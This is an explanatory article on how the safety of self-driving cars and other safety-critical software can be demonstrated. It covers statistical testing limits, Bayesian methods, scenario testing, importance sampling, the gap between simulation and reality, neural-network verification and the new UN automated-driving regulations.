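A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. A tester would therefore have to observe a billion hours without a failure to be 50% sure that the system would survive another billion.

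A company's record does not help much either. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that its next product will meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if the last n products all did and nothing else is known. After five successes in a row, that chance is 86%. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and they knew of no good way to measure similarity between software products.

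### What the 1993 arguments leave open

Both papers show that testing cannot confirm extreme reliability before software goes into service, not that such reliability is impossible. Aircraft software may meet its target without anyone being able to prove it. At the time, the guidance for certifying aircraft software set no numerical target for software errors, because the available methods could not support one, and relied instead on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this replaced one insufficient method with another.

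These arguments do not rule out testing for less demanding targets. A nuclear shutdown system acts only when something has gone wrong, so engineers can state its target per demand instead of per hour. To show a failure probability of one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 demands without a failure, which they may be able to simulate. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow engineers to assume anything better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms as well. Butler and Finelli accept a similar exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the aviation target needs only about 16 days of testing. This does not help with a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

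Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They had proposed none, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence engineers can practically collect. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifted some of the doubt from the number of tests to the test equipment, including whether it could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

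Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more positive. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards have to cover all cases, so they are unlikely to require quantification, and companies that merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His argument is compatible with the 1993 papers, because a company that cannot demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours may still learn something important by demonstrating one in 10,000 hours.

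### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have verified its backup system or built similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior knowledge with test results, but engineers normally have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify all those probabilities, and when a test produces few or no failures, arbitrary choices about them can determine the result.

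*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a few beliefs that an assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its design goal. It then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed an early version based on limited expert judgement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. After n miles without a death, the lowest confidence that fits the assessor's beliefs is

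confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here p is the death rate per mile that the company wants to claim, ε is a stricter design goal, and θ is the assessor's confidence before the test that the car meets that goal. In the worst case, the car either only just meets the goal or has a death rate just above p, where a car that fails the claim is hardest to detect.

Suppose the company wants to claim that its car is as safe as human drivers, so p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The design goal is 100 times better, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets it. Her odds are then 9 to 1 in favour, and she needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. The number of miles that raises the odds this far is

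n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million

This matches the figure in Zhao and colleagues' paper and is about a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, her odds are 1 to 9 and have to increase 171-fold, which takes about 476 million miles. If she starts at 50%, she needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure.

The weak point is the prior confidence. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test miles, so a company can greatly reduce its testing by persuading her to be optimistic. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past products, 90% confidence would require eight earlier cars that all met the same goal. Confirming that even one of them was 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. The confidence therefore has to come from engineering evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple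 backup systems that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. Their argument is more convincing for a fallback that stops the car than for a checker that has to detect every pedestrian.

One death during the test raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, if the assessor also believes that no car can have a death rate below one in 10¹⁵ miles. The most pessimistic assumption is now that a car meeting the goal would be so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet the goal. In RAND's calculation, one death adds only about 60% to the distance.

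### Expanding the fleet in stages

A company can put a small fleet of cars on the road without first proving that they will be safe for their whole working lives, then add more as the evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an earlier proposal to combine this gradual rollout with conservative Bayesian inference. At each stage, assessors calculate the lowest probability, consistent with what they know, that the system will avoid failure for a limited time ahead.

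Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a simple fallback has no dangerous fault, and assumes nothing about how often it would fail if it has one. After a million failure-free miles, she can put the chance of a dangerous failure in the next million at no more than about 2.6%. If the company limits the next stage to 100,000 miles, the chance falls below 0.4%. For someone with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 50% and 9%.

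Confidence that the fallback is faultless also limits the total risk. However long the rollout lasts, the assessor initially puts the chance that the fallback will ever fail dangerously at no more than 10%. This reasoning does not work for a perception network, because nobody expects one to be faultless. The first stage also has no earlier miles to rely on, so a company needs some other protection, such as trained operators who can take over.

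Staged deployment still puts the public at risk, because passengers and pedestrians are part of the test. Kalra and Paddock nevertheless thought pilot programmes might be essential before widespread use, and recommended rules that change as evidence comes in. Kalra also warned that overly strict safety standards might prevent widespread deployment, which would be the real test. That argument is stronger if each stage is small and the company has agreed in advance what would make it stop.

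### What if the records don't say how the system failed?

These calculations depend on the company's records. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that either allows the driving software's plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. Some records distinguish these two kinds of failure, while others count them together.

Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference if the monitor never fails. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. The assessor started out 90% confident that it failed no more than about once in nine billion decisions, and wants to return to the confidence she had just before the failure. The calculation requires roughly ten billion more correct decisions if she does not know which type of failure occurred, and about ten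 trillion if she knows the type and takes it into account.

A fleet of 10,000 cars running day and night, with each monitor making ten decisions a second, would produce ten billion decisions in about a day and ten trillion in just over three years.

Knowing the type of failure makes the result more cautious because it allows a more pessimistic explanation. A good monitor's mistakes may almost all be false alarms, in which case a missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. Someone who knows only that a failure occurred cannot draw that conclusion. In another of Salako and Muhammad's cases, the assessor has evidence that the monitor must fail sometimes, but no evidence that a good monitor would make both kinds of mistake. A single failure of known type then reduces her guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it.

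When records are incomplete, Salako and Muhammad suggest that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest. For two failures, the possible combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

Their numbers are illustrative, and they do not translate the monitor's failure rate into deaths or injuries. It still seems sensible to record false alarms and missed dangers separately, because their consequences are very different. But it can be difficult to tell which type occurred. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a collision or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and they may get it wrong.

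### Are a million miles a million trials?

The formulas so far treat every mile or decision as a separate trial with the same chance of failure. But a car that takes ten pictures of the same pedestrian in one second has not passed ten independent tests. Similarly, a million miles on the same quiet streets provide less evidence than a million on varied roads.

To test how much this matters, Salako and Muhammad used a model in which the result of each decision can depend on the one before. They found that with even a little doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence can rise at first as the failure-free run gets longer, then fall towards zero. A very long run of successes may mean only that the system has stayed in easy conditions. The assessor therefore needs many trials and evidence that they included difficult conditions.

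Deaths are too rare to show a trend during testing, so companies may want to use disengagements instead. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) found that models of the trend in Waymo's disengagements could help with planning tests, but they warned against treating a falling rate as proof of safety. As the software improves, operators may trust it more and pay less attention, so the rate could fall partly because operators fail to take over when they should.

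### What evidence survives a change?

A car that has driven safely in one city may encounter different roads and weather in the next. A software update raises a similar problem, because the new version has not yet been driven. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit on how much worse the new fault might be.

Discarding all the old miles would be too strict if the change is small. Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how much those miles should still count as evidence. Suppose the car has already driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to support the claim in the earlier example. The assessor must then decide how confident she is that the car will be at least as safe in the new city or with the new software.

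| Confidence that the change does not reduce safety | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice the 69 million miles the original car needed. The original calculation started with 90% confidence that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers. For the new version, the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse than the old one. If she has independent reasons to think the new version meets the design goal, such as verification of its backup system, she should include them in the calculation.

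A company's history alone can hardly justify 99% confidence that its next update won't make the car less safe. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, the company would need 98 earlier updates, none of which had made the car less safe, and it would have to drive many miles to establish that for each one. Littlewood and Strigini also cite evidence that some large programs, after a long history of fixes, reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

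Keeping the parts of the car separate preserves more of the evidence after an update. If the update changes the perception network but not the brakes or the fallback, the tests of how quickly the car stops remain valid. The record of how often the fallback prevents accidents is less reliable, because the new network may make different mistakes and trigger the fallback in situations where it has never been used.

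Engineers can also reuse recordings of earlier drives, running the new software on the same camera and radar data to see whether it still detects the pedestrians that the old version detected. But if the new version would have braked or steered differently, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, so engineers have to simulate it.

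## What can simulated and staged tests show?

Simulation also lets engineers choose which situations a car faces. On a real motorway, a test team might drive for days before another car cut in dangerously close. A simulator can produce a close cut-in on every run, and a test team can stage one on a closed track. Testing a car in chosen situations is called *scenario-based testing*, and it finds failures much faster than ordinary driving does. To estimate how often a car will fail, though, engineers also need to know how common each scenario is on the road and whether the simulated car behaves like the real one.

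### From a description to a test run

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, set out four levels of detail at which engineers describe a scenario. For a cut-in, with invented numbers, they might look like this:

| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the self-driving car's path. |
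| Abstract | The same description in a form that software can read. |
| Logical | The self-driving car travels at 80 to 130 km/h. The other car is 10 to 50 km/h slower, arrives 5 to 50 metres ahead and takes 2 to 6 seconds to change lanes. |
| Concrete | The self-driving car travels at 110 km/h. The other car travels at 80 km/h, arrives 20 metres ahead and takes 3 seconds to change lanes. |

Only a concrete scenario can be run. In this one, the self-driving car closes the gap to the other car at 8.3 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it uses up 9.1 metres of the gap before the speeds match. It therefore avoids a collision by about 11 metres when the gap is 20 metres, but would hit the other car if the gap were 8 metres.

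Four parameters with ten values each give 10,000 concrete versions of this cut-in, and ten parameters give ten billion, so engineers have to choose which ones to run.

### How ISO 34502 chooses scenarios

ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), which covers motorways and similar roads, bases the choice of scenarios on *risk factors*, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. A scenario with at least one risk factor is a *critical scenario*. The standard's annexes deal separately with problems of traffic, perception and vehicle control. For the cut-in, these might be a short gap, spray that hides the other car, and a wet road.

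Engineers first decide what the tests have to show. This may be that something goes wrong no more often than a set limit, or that the system compares well with a competent and careful human driver. They then define the relevant range of scenarios, derive the critical ones, pick concrete runs and divide these between simulation, track and road. In the example, a driver who took a second to react would need a gap of 13.3 metres to avoid a collision. A car that collides only when the gap is below 9.1 metres would do better than that driver, even though it fails some of the runs.

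A list of scenarios built this way doesn't depend on how any particular car works, so a regulator can use it for cars from different makers, but it doesn't cover the weaknesses of a particular machine-learning model. ISO 34502 leaves those weaknesses to analyses that start from the system itself. The standard must be used together with ISO 21448, which also covers hazards that nobody has listed yet.

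### What does 100% coverage mean?

Test teams often report *coverage*. In the simplest version, they divide each parameter's range into bins and calculate the share of bins that at least one run reached. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage for each of four parameters after more than 1,000 runs. There were 7 bins for the car's speed, 5 for the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist, 8 for the angle of approach and 9 for the starting distance.

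Nine well-chosen runs would be enough to get that score, because each run reaches one bin of every parameter and no parameter has more than nine bins. The four parameters have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 = 2,520 combinations of bins, and 1,000 runs can reach at most 40% of them.

*WM-Cov* (2026) also counts pairs of bins, because failures often arise from a combination of conditions. Covering every pair here would take at least 72 runs. Those runs would reveal a failure that needs high speed and a short distance, but could miss one that also needs a particular angle. The overall score depends on how much weight the tester gives to each parameter and to the pairs.

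A bin can also count as covered even if half of it is dangerous. If one bin contains gaps from 5 to 10 metres, a passing run at 9.5 metres covers the bin even if the car would crash at 8 metres.

*Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes other measures, which count the requirements or situations that the tests have reached. None of these measures can include a condition that nobody has defined as a parameter, such as a ladder sticking out of the back of the other car. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that a company that collects driving data in the wrong way may never reach full coverage, even with unlimited data.

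Coverage also says nothing about frequency. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario. In simplified form, this is

failure probability = Σ (share of scenario in real driving × probability of failing in it)

Suppose a car passes 99 of 100 kinds of scenario and always fails the other one. If that kind makes up one in a million of the scenarios the car meets, the car fails once in a million scenarios. If it makes up one in a hundred, the car fails 10,000 times as often. The test coverage and pass rate are the same in both cases.

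For this reason, Zhao and colleagues regard scenario-based testing as better suited to finding faults than to deciding whether a car is ready. They don't think it is always the best way to find faults either, because a search for difficult scenarios may turn up many faults that would cause a failure once in thousands of years, while ordinary driving exposes the ones that matter most.

### Importance sampling

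Testers can get both speed and a failure rate if they know how much more often a scenario occurs in their tests than on the road. They deliberately run dangerous scenarios too often, then count each failure for less. This is *importance sampling*, and the estimate is

P ≈ (1/N) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs and xᵢ is the scenario in run i. The value of fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The last part is the weight, where p is how likely the scenario is in real driving and q is how likely it is in the tests.

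The typical error of a failure count is about the square root of the count, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the car fails in one run in a million, plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to produce them. If the tester makes every failure 10,000 times likelier, one run in 100 fails and about 10,000 runs are enough. Each of the 100 failures then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, which gives

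(100 × 1/10,000) / 10,000 = one in a million

This works only if the weights are right. If real drivers leave short gaps three times as often as the traffic data suggest, and short gaps cause all the failures, the estimate will be a third of the true failure rate. More runs will shrink the estimate's margin of error without correcting this mistake.

Choosing the test scenarios is a subtler problem. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies the method to language models, gives the ideal choice, which is to sample each case in proportion to how common it is multiplied by how likely it is to cause a failure. But a tester who knew both quantities for every case could calculate the failure rate without running any tests. In practice, software runs some tests, samples more heavily around the cases that failed, and repeats.

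A sampling method can keep returning to the failures it found first. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a mathematical test problem with three separate failure regions, one of which is easy to miss. A method that misses it gives a biased estimate of the failure probability.

Suppose a car has two weaknesses, short gaps and motorcycles, and each causes one failure in a million real scenarios. The tester concentrates on short gaps, and the dangerous motorcycle scenarios come up only once in 100 million test runs. After 10,000 runs, the tester will almost certainly have seen no dangerous motorcycle scenarios and will report half the true failure rate. If one does come up, its weight is 100, and that run raises the estimate to about 1%, which is 5,000 times too high.

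*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits these weights by mixing ordinary scenarios back in. If a tenth of the runs follow real traffic, no run can have a weight above 10. This prevents extremely high estimates, but 10,000 runs would still almost certainly miss the motorcycles.

### How much faster is it?

The best-known demonstration on self-driving cars is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). The researchers trained the simulated traffic around the car to make dangerous moves at critical moments. They removed uneventful moments, which make up most driving, from the training data because the traffic model could learn nothing useful from them. Compared with simulating everyday traffic, their method reduced the amount of testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

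They also tried the method with a real car on motorway and city test tracks, using augmented reality to surround the car with virtual traffic. If the same speed-up applied to RAND's 275 million miles, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough. But the speed-up is relative to a model of normal traffic, and the result can be no more accurate than that model.

Later work has moved from research software to commercial products. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learned search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where plain random simulation had found none. The researchers then grouped similar failures and identified the moments in each run that most influenced the outcome, which helps engineers decide what to fix. These methods can find failures even if the weights are wrong, but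 estimating how often the truck will fail requires correct weights.

### Does the simulator give the right answer?

A simulator gives *false confidence* if a car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a *false alarm* if the reverse happens. False confidence is the more serious error because it can put a dangerous car on the road, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated tests with tests of a full-size car on a Californian track. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitating partway. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one collision, while 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The car and the dummy followed broadly similar paths in both settings,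 but the closest distance between them differed.

Simulation was clearly useful for choosing what to test on the track. But these percentages could come from as few as 8 unsafe runs and 15 safe ones, all versions of a single scenario.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) found much larger disagreements using a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested two driving systems. One found obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and planned a path round them. The other was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The researchers ran matching tests in four ways. One was mixed reality, in which the real car used its real sensors and virtual objects were added to the data.

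| Share of runs that failed | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator caused false confidence in one system and false alarms about the other. For the camera network, the direction of the error also varied between rooms. A company therefore can't correct a simulator's results by assuming that they always overstate or always understate performance.

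The simulated car also travelled about 30% further than the real one for the same throttle commands. But when the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed every run in both simulation and reality, so the failures came from perception. This fits the good results for mixed reality, which uses real sensor data. There were very few runs, and a model car in a laboratory is very different from a car on a motorway, but a disagreement of 5 out of 5 is hard to attribute to chance.

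Simulators can also give different results for the same scenario. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios in a detailed simulator and in a simple one that gives the driving software the true positions of everything around it. The two simulators' results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Most of the matching results were passes, and both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

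The cut-in gave the starkest result. The simple simulator found no failures in six searches of about 600 tests each. The detailed one found an average of 129 in about 320 tests, where a failure meant that the cars came within half a second of colliding. (These searches look for trouble, so 40% isn't the car's failure rate in traffic.)

Sorokin and colleagues trained software to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only in those cases. This method found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. However, when they reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 16% to 20% failed in the detailed one. The method is therefore useful for finding faults but a poor basis for saying that a car is safe.

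Few researchers check whether simulated and real tests produce the same result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. More realistic simulated images may not change what the car does, but a small timing error can turn a near miss into a crash.

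Under the rule of three from road testing, a company would need to repeat about 3,000 randomly chosen simulated passes on a track, without a failure, to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 simulated passes would fail there. It would need the same number of track tests even if it had simulated billions of miles.

### A standard for simulators

In October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for qualifying *virtual test environments*, meaning the simulators and related tools that companies use to test automated driving. It covers open-loop tests, in which the software responds to fixed input, and closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it works at three levels:

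- **Performance** of the simulation environment.
- **Process**, meaning how its makers developed it.
- **Usage**, meaning how the test team uses it.

The usage level matters because no simulator is valid for everything. One that matches reality for cut-ins in dry weather may be useless for pedestrians at dusk, as the model car's change of room suggests. The standard also supports the evidence that manufacturers must supply under UN Regulation No. 185 to show that their test environments are credible.

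The scheme does not cover validating individual models of sensors or vehicle dynamics, and ISO says the scheme does not evaluate the driving system either. The first exclusion is important because perception caused the false confidence in the model-car experiment. Like ISO/PAS 8800, the document is a provisional specification, and it is too new for anyone to know whether qualified simulators predict real failures better than unqualified ones.

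### Can engineers prove that a network is safe?

The tests described so far try individual cases. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a property holds for every case in a stated set. For a neural network, the usual aim is to prove *local robustness*, meaning that if the network recognises a pedestrian in a picture, no small change to that picture will alter the answer. An ordinary robustness test instead adds noise or blur to the picture many times and counts the wrong answers.

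The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers both approaches. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to state and check a property, but engineers have to decide which property matters and how large a change the network should withstand.

One common method tracks ranges of numbers through the network. For example, if one step calculates 2a − b, and the allowed changes keep a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The software repeats this through every layer until it has a range for each label's final score. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, this proves that none of the allowed changes can make the network choose a different label.

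The calculated ranges tend to become too wide as they pass through the layers, so this method can fail to prove a statement that is true. Exact methods split the problem into cases. The most common type of artificial neuron either passes on a positive value or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these two behaviors. The software has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

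In 2017, researchers at Stanford University verified properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property was that the network never advises that no action is needed when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. By 2022, the annual competition for verification tools included an image network with about 138 million weights, but the tasks for that network involved small changes to particular pictures, and some allowed only a few pixels to change.

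The aircraft property is more useful than the picture property, even though the aircraft network is far smaller. The aircraft network's inputs have a physical meaning, so engineers can use them to describe a whole class of dangerous encounters. Nobody can describe the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian, so the picture proof covers only small changes to one photograph. It doesn't cover the next photograph from the same camera if the pedestrian has taken a step, because that changes many pixels by more than the proof allows.

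Local robustness also means only that the network's answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. If a network labels a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, a tool may be able to prove that the wrong label will persist under every small change in brightness. Even when the label is correct, proving that it is stable proves nothing about the rest of the car. Uber's software in Tempe kept losing the record of the woman's movement, and no proof about a single picture would have revealed that.

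## Why is a pass mark for failure hard to write, and what do regulators ask for instead?

Regulators have written a pass mark for the cut-in, when another car moves into the lane ahead. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the person behind the wheel does something else. The system must avoid any cut-in collision that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided. The regulation describes that driver in numbers, so a tester can calculate which collisions the system should have avoided.

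The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice the other car moving over and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at 0.774 g, or 7.59 metres per second squared. If the self-driving car is closing on the other car at 10 metres a second, the model driver needs a gap of

10 × 1.15 + 10² / (2 × 7.59) = 11.5 + 6.6 ≈ 18 metres

A system fails if it hits a car that arrives 25 metres ahead. If the car arrives 12 metres ahead, the model driver would have crashed too, so the collision doesn't count against the system.

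The calculation leaves out the time braking takes to build up. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the parameters of a second driver model from the same regulation, including a limit of 12.65 metres per second cubed on how quickly braking can increase. At that rate, the first driver takes 0.6 seconds to reach full braking and needs about 21 metres.

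The second driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared. By the simpler calculation, that driver needs about 16 metres, and could therefore avoid a collision after a cut-in at 17 metres, while the first driver could not. The physics is the same for both, so somebody had to decide how good a driver the system should match.

### Why can't regulators do this for every situation?

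A few numbers can describe a cut-in, and little else in the scene matters. Most situations in which a self-driving car can fail are harder to describe.

A pass mark for failure is hard to write partly because no one can list every way a system might fail. A regulator who adds a test for people on skateboards still has no test for the next unforeseen case. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on weapon systems, compares them with road traffic and concludes that requirements, verification and validation are necessarily incomplete in both. Developers can reduce the remaining risk but cannot eliminate it.

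Severity also depends on where a failure happens. An error of half a metre in a car's planned path may do no harm in an empty lane but kill a cyclist in a narrow street. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested driving models that combine vision, language and action, measuring how much disturbance they could take in each kind of scene before the error in their planned path exceeded a 15% budget. The threshold was the same for stop signals and overtaking, but failures beyond it were severe at stop signals and mild when overtaking. A single limit on disturbance would treat the two alike, so the paper proposes recording both the threshold and the severity for each kind of scene.

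Manufacturers can also design a product to pass a fixed test. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only while the test lasted. Even without cheating, engineers who know that the test involves another car cutting in on a dry, straight road will spend their time on dry, straight roads.

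Agreeing on a number also takes time. The first version of Regulation No. 157 covered speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Regulators raised the limit to 130 km/h two years after the regulation took effect. A company can change its driving software many times in two years without any change to the test.

### The UN's new rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules come in two closely related texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, or GTR 26, belongs to a separate agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

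The drafters chose to give tests like the cut-in a smaller role. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The session report is in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a database of vehicle regulation documents.

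The rules do set requirements for how the car drives, but these are broad. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, quotes several from the January 2026 draft of GTR 26 in its comments to the American regulator, NHTSA.

| Wording in the draft | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". | Which driver, and how to measure the comparison |
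| Its driving "shall not cause collisions". | When the system counts as the cause |
| It "shall comply with traffic rules". | What to do when a local rule calls for discretion |
| After a collision, it remains "stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". | How long the car should wait in a live traffic lane |

Read literally, the second row sets a pass mark of zero, the strictest possible, and no finite test can show that a system meets it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the text sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer has to show in several ways that the system is free from "unreasonable risk".

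The manufacturer must run a safety management system covering development, production, deployment and service, with periodic internal and external audits. It must also write a safety case for the automated driving system, in which it describes the operational design domain, the hazards and what it has done about them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Evidence for the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible, and ISO/PAS 34506 is meant to help them do this. They would also have to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools under an amendment that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) dates to two weeks before the vote. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. The amendment applies the detailed rules on confirmatory track tests only when someone conducts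 or requires such tests, so an authority may not always have to run its own.

The same amendment requires manufacturers to describe how each driving feature responds to failures. The response may be a fallback, redundant parts, different kinds of system doing the same job, or the removal of automated functions. If the car can't continue, it has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's name for a minimal risk condition.

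The draft's rule that a car must stay where it is after a collision seems to be a direct response to the Cruise crash in San Francisco. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in much of the United States. Until it does, the car has to stay there, even on a fast road.

### Monitoring in service

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, describes three layers of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences, and periodic reports on trends. A data recorder in each vehicle keeps the information investigators need.

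One reportable event is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when the car needs one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a gap in this rule that SAE International pointed out in April 2026. The regulation does not require a report if the car reaches that condition but stops somewhere unsafe, or if it gets into a conflict with other traffic on the way. The Cruise dragging would still be reportable, because it injured someone. But the Waymo cars that stopped in junctions during the San Francisco power cut in one sense did what the rule requires.

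Regulators would like warning before anyone is hurt. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on measurements that might provide it, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists among recent filings. Distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, comparing the distances would identify the crash as riskier about 88% of the time.

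That is useful for tracking a trend across a fleet but less useful for judging a single event, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would be false. The crashes also involved human drivers, and a driving system may get into trouble in ways that a short following distance doesn't reveal.

### When do the rules take effect?

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that Regulation No. 185 was expected to enter into force in about a month. The United Nations' formal notice (2026), issued on 30 July 2026, gives a much later date. Countries have six months to object, and unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

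GTR 26 has a different legal status. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the vote formally establishes a global technical regulation, and each country in the agreement is then expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it can't adopt it explains why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

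A guidance and interpretation document is also meant to help authorities and manufacturers judge what evidence is enough. It advises them on how to structure a safety case and show that each requirement has been met. The drafters sent a version to the UN forum in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), adoption could follow in March 2027, so Regulation No. 185 may be in force for some weeks before the guidance is final. The guidance cannot add requirements, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes the regulations as the only authoritative texts.

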